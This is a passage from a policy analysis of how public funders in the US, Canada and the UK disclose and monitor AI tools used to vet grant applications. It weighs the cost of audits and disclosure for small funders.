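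Reclassification can correct an honest mistake, but it is also the easiest way to comply, because a system no longer classified as high-impact needs none of the safeguards. An outsider could not tell a correction from avoidance without knowing how each agency uses the system. FedScoop had earlier found that agencies varied in how thoroughly they decided which systems were high-impact.

The public can see part of this in the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish every year. Agencies reported roughly 3,600 uses for 2025, according to FedScoop. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include pilots and systems still in development. For a deployed high-impact system, the agency must state whether it has a process for ongoing monitoring. The question is multiple-choice, so readers learn whether a monitoring process exists but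 not what it found.

The instructions also let agencies report some common uses collectively, including "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report". An agency might report its use of AI to summarise grant proposals this way instead of listing it separately. It could not do so if it considered the use high-impact, so how much the public learns depends on the agency's own classification.

### Grant tools missing from the inventories

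The US Department of Transportation has an AI tool that investigates researchers who are close to winning a grant. Its senior AI adviser, Neil Chaudhry, described the tool at a conference in Washington, according to a Vanguard USA article that relays a report by Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on government technology. The tool looks for links to Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, including money that passes through several layers of venture capital funds. Chaudhry said it does not select people by race or nationality.

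Mistakes seem likely in this kind of search. Two people may share a name, or a fund may have an investor the researcher has never heard of. If officials then refuse the grant, the result is a false negative for an application that reviewers had already found promising.

Nextgov/FCW could not find the tool in the department's latest inventory, and the department did not respond to its request for comment. The tool may have been too new for that edition, or the department may have had a legal reason to withhold it. OMB lets agencies leave out information that the law protects, but they may not omit information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

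The department must monitor a high-impact tool whether or not the tool is in the inventory, so it may be checking this one carefully. But Chaudhry did not name the model or say how many grants it had reviewed. Applicants who don't know that a tool exists cannot ask for its error rate or dispute its findings. The department may also be using AI on grants beyond this one tool. Its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said in July 2026 that AI was helping the department review its many grant applications (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*).

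In a similar case, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) planned to launch a tool by the end of September 2026 to analyse how grant holders spend about $77 billion a year. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* reports that no matching tool appeared in HUD's inventory, although a source at the agency said staff were updating it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, considered the tool "pretty clearly" high-impact, which would require the safeguards to be ready at launch. Housing advocates worried that small organisations could not afford to contest the software's mistakes.

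The Pentagon doesn't have to publish an AI inventory. An inspector general found that it had not asked for enough staff to check the foreign ties of researchers on more than 27,000 awards. It had two overseers and now plans to automate the vetting, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). If software flagged only 2% of the awards, two people would have more than 540 cases to check. M-25-21's monitoring duties still apply to the Pentagon's high-impact AI unless the software is part of a national security system, but the public has no inventory to check for it.

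By contrast, the Labor Department lists its tool for reviewing grant documents in its inventory. FedScoop used the entry to describe the tool's purpose and obtained further details through a public records request.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's directive comes closest to requiring what a funder needs. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about the people and organisations an institution serves. Before launch, the institution must complete and publish an impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. After launch, it must monitor outcomes on a schedule, publish information on how well the system works, and tell people how to challenge a decision.

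The directive binds the three federal agencies that fund most academic research, including the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, but not charities or provincial funders. If one of these agencies used AI to remove applications before review, the directive would almost certainly apply. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that only chooses reviewers, because such software does not assess the applicant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the health institutes already use software of this kind. The directive leaves institutions to decide which outcomes to monitor, so a funder could track processing times and appeals without auditing any rejections.

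Under the UK's disclosure standard, government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record explains how the tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The requirement is government policy, not a statute, and it also applies to public bodies outside the departments if they deliver public services or deal directly with the public.

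UKRI is one of those outside bodies, and it is debatable whether running competitions for researchers counts as a public service in this sense. Its planned retrospective trial would not need a record either way, because the results will not influence live decisions. The case for requiring a record would be stronger for live triage. The standard does not cover charities such as Wellcome.

### AI that grant holders use

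American proposals to regulate "AI in grants" often concern something else, namely the AI that organisations buy or build with grant money. Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* is a policy memo about this problem. One of its examples is a HUD grant for the safety of public housing residents. HUD set few conditions, and local officials bought facial recognition cameras and used them to watch and evict residents. HUD later banned automated surveillance in future grants, according to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI governance in federal grantmaking. (A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity, in which an agency announces a competition and its conditions.)

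In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that applicants disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail for high-risk uses. It also proposes that OMB add AI risk assessments to its general rules for grants, and that agencies put AI experts on judging panels and monitor the AI after the award. Congress could require agencies to cut off money for repeated or serious violations. The memo uses "AI Screening Problem" to mean that human judges may fail to spot applicants who exaggerate what their AI can do.

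An agency could adopt all these proposals and still run an unmonitored triage model. M-25-21, by contrast, covers AI that agencies use themselves but generally not AI that grant holders buy. If a city applied for federal money to buy predictive policing software, the agency's model could misjudge the application, and the software could also go unchecked.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, convened 11 experts for *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) to discuss AI in federal contracting and in research awards for small companies. They recommended testing the accuracy of proposal-review tools before and during use, and suggested a formal appeals process that could trace a decision back to its reasons. One said agencies should tell applicants when they use AI to review proposals. These are suggestions, but the experts also warned that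 improper AI evaluations could break existing procurement or grant regulations. An applicant may therefore have grounds for a challenge even where no AI-specific rule applies.

### The case against heavier duties

The cost of monitoring is heaviest for small funders. By the earlier estimate, 30 audits would cost the "la Caixa" Foundation about €45,000, or 0.2% of the more than €25 million it awarded in 2023. For a charity that awards €1 million a year, the same audits at that price would cost 4.5% of the amount it awards. The charity would also need someone who could design the audit and interpret the results. According to GAO, even federal agencies lack technical staff. Its experts also complained about a cumbersome process for authorising new technology.

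A fixed accuracy standard would make little sense for such a charity. If it removed 15 applications a year, it would need ten years to show that fewer than 2% of its removals were wrong, because that would take about 150 audits without an error. The charity might do better to give up triage, though applicants could be worse off if that left its reviewers overworked.

Another objection is that human panels have no comparable duty, although they reject far more applications than triage does. A model's mistakes can affect more applications than any one reviewer's, which justifies checking the model but not holding it to a standard that no panel could meet.

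Strict rules could also push funders to use AI in less visible ways. If a flag triggers audits and appeals but a summary doesn't, a funder has a reason to replace its flags with summaries, whose errors are harder to trace. To prevent this, a rule would have to depend on how much the AI influences the decision, as M-25-21's does, and someone other than the funder would have to be able to check how that influence was classified.

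Disclosure is much cheaper than auditing because a funder that uses triage already knows how many applications the AI flagged, how many flags its checkers rejected and how many applications it removed. Even a small charity could publish these figures at almost no cost. Applicants would then know that AI had screened their proposals, and outsiders could ask why a funder had removed hundreds of applications without auditing any of them. The figures would not show the error rate.
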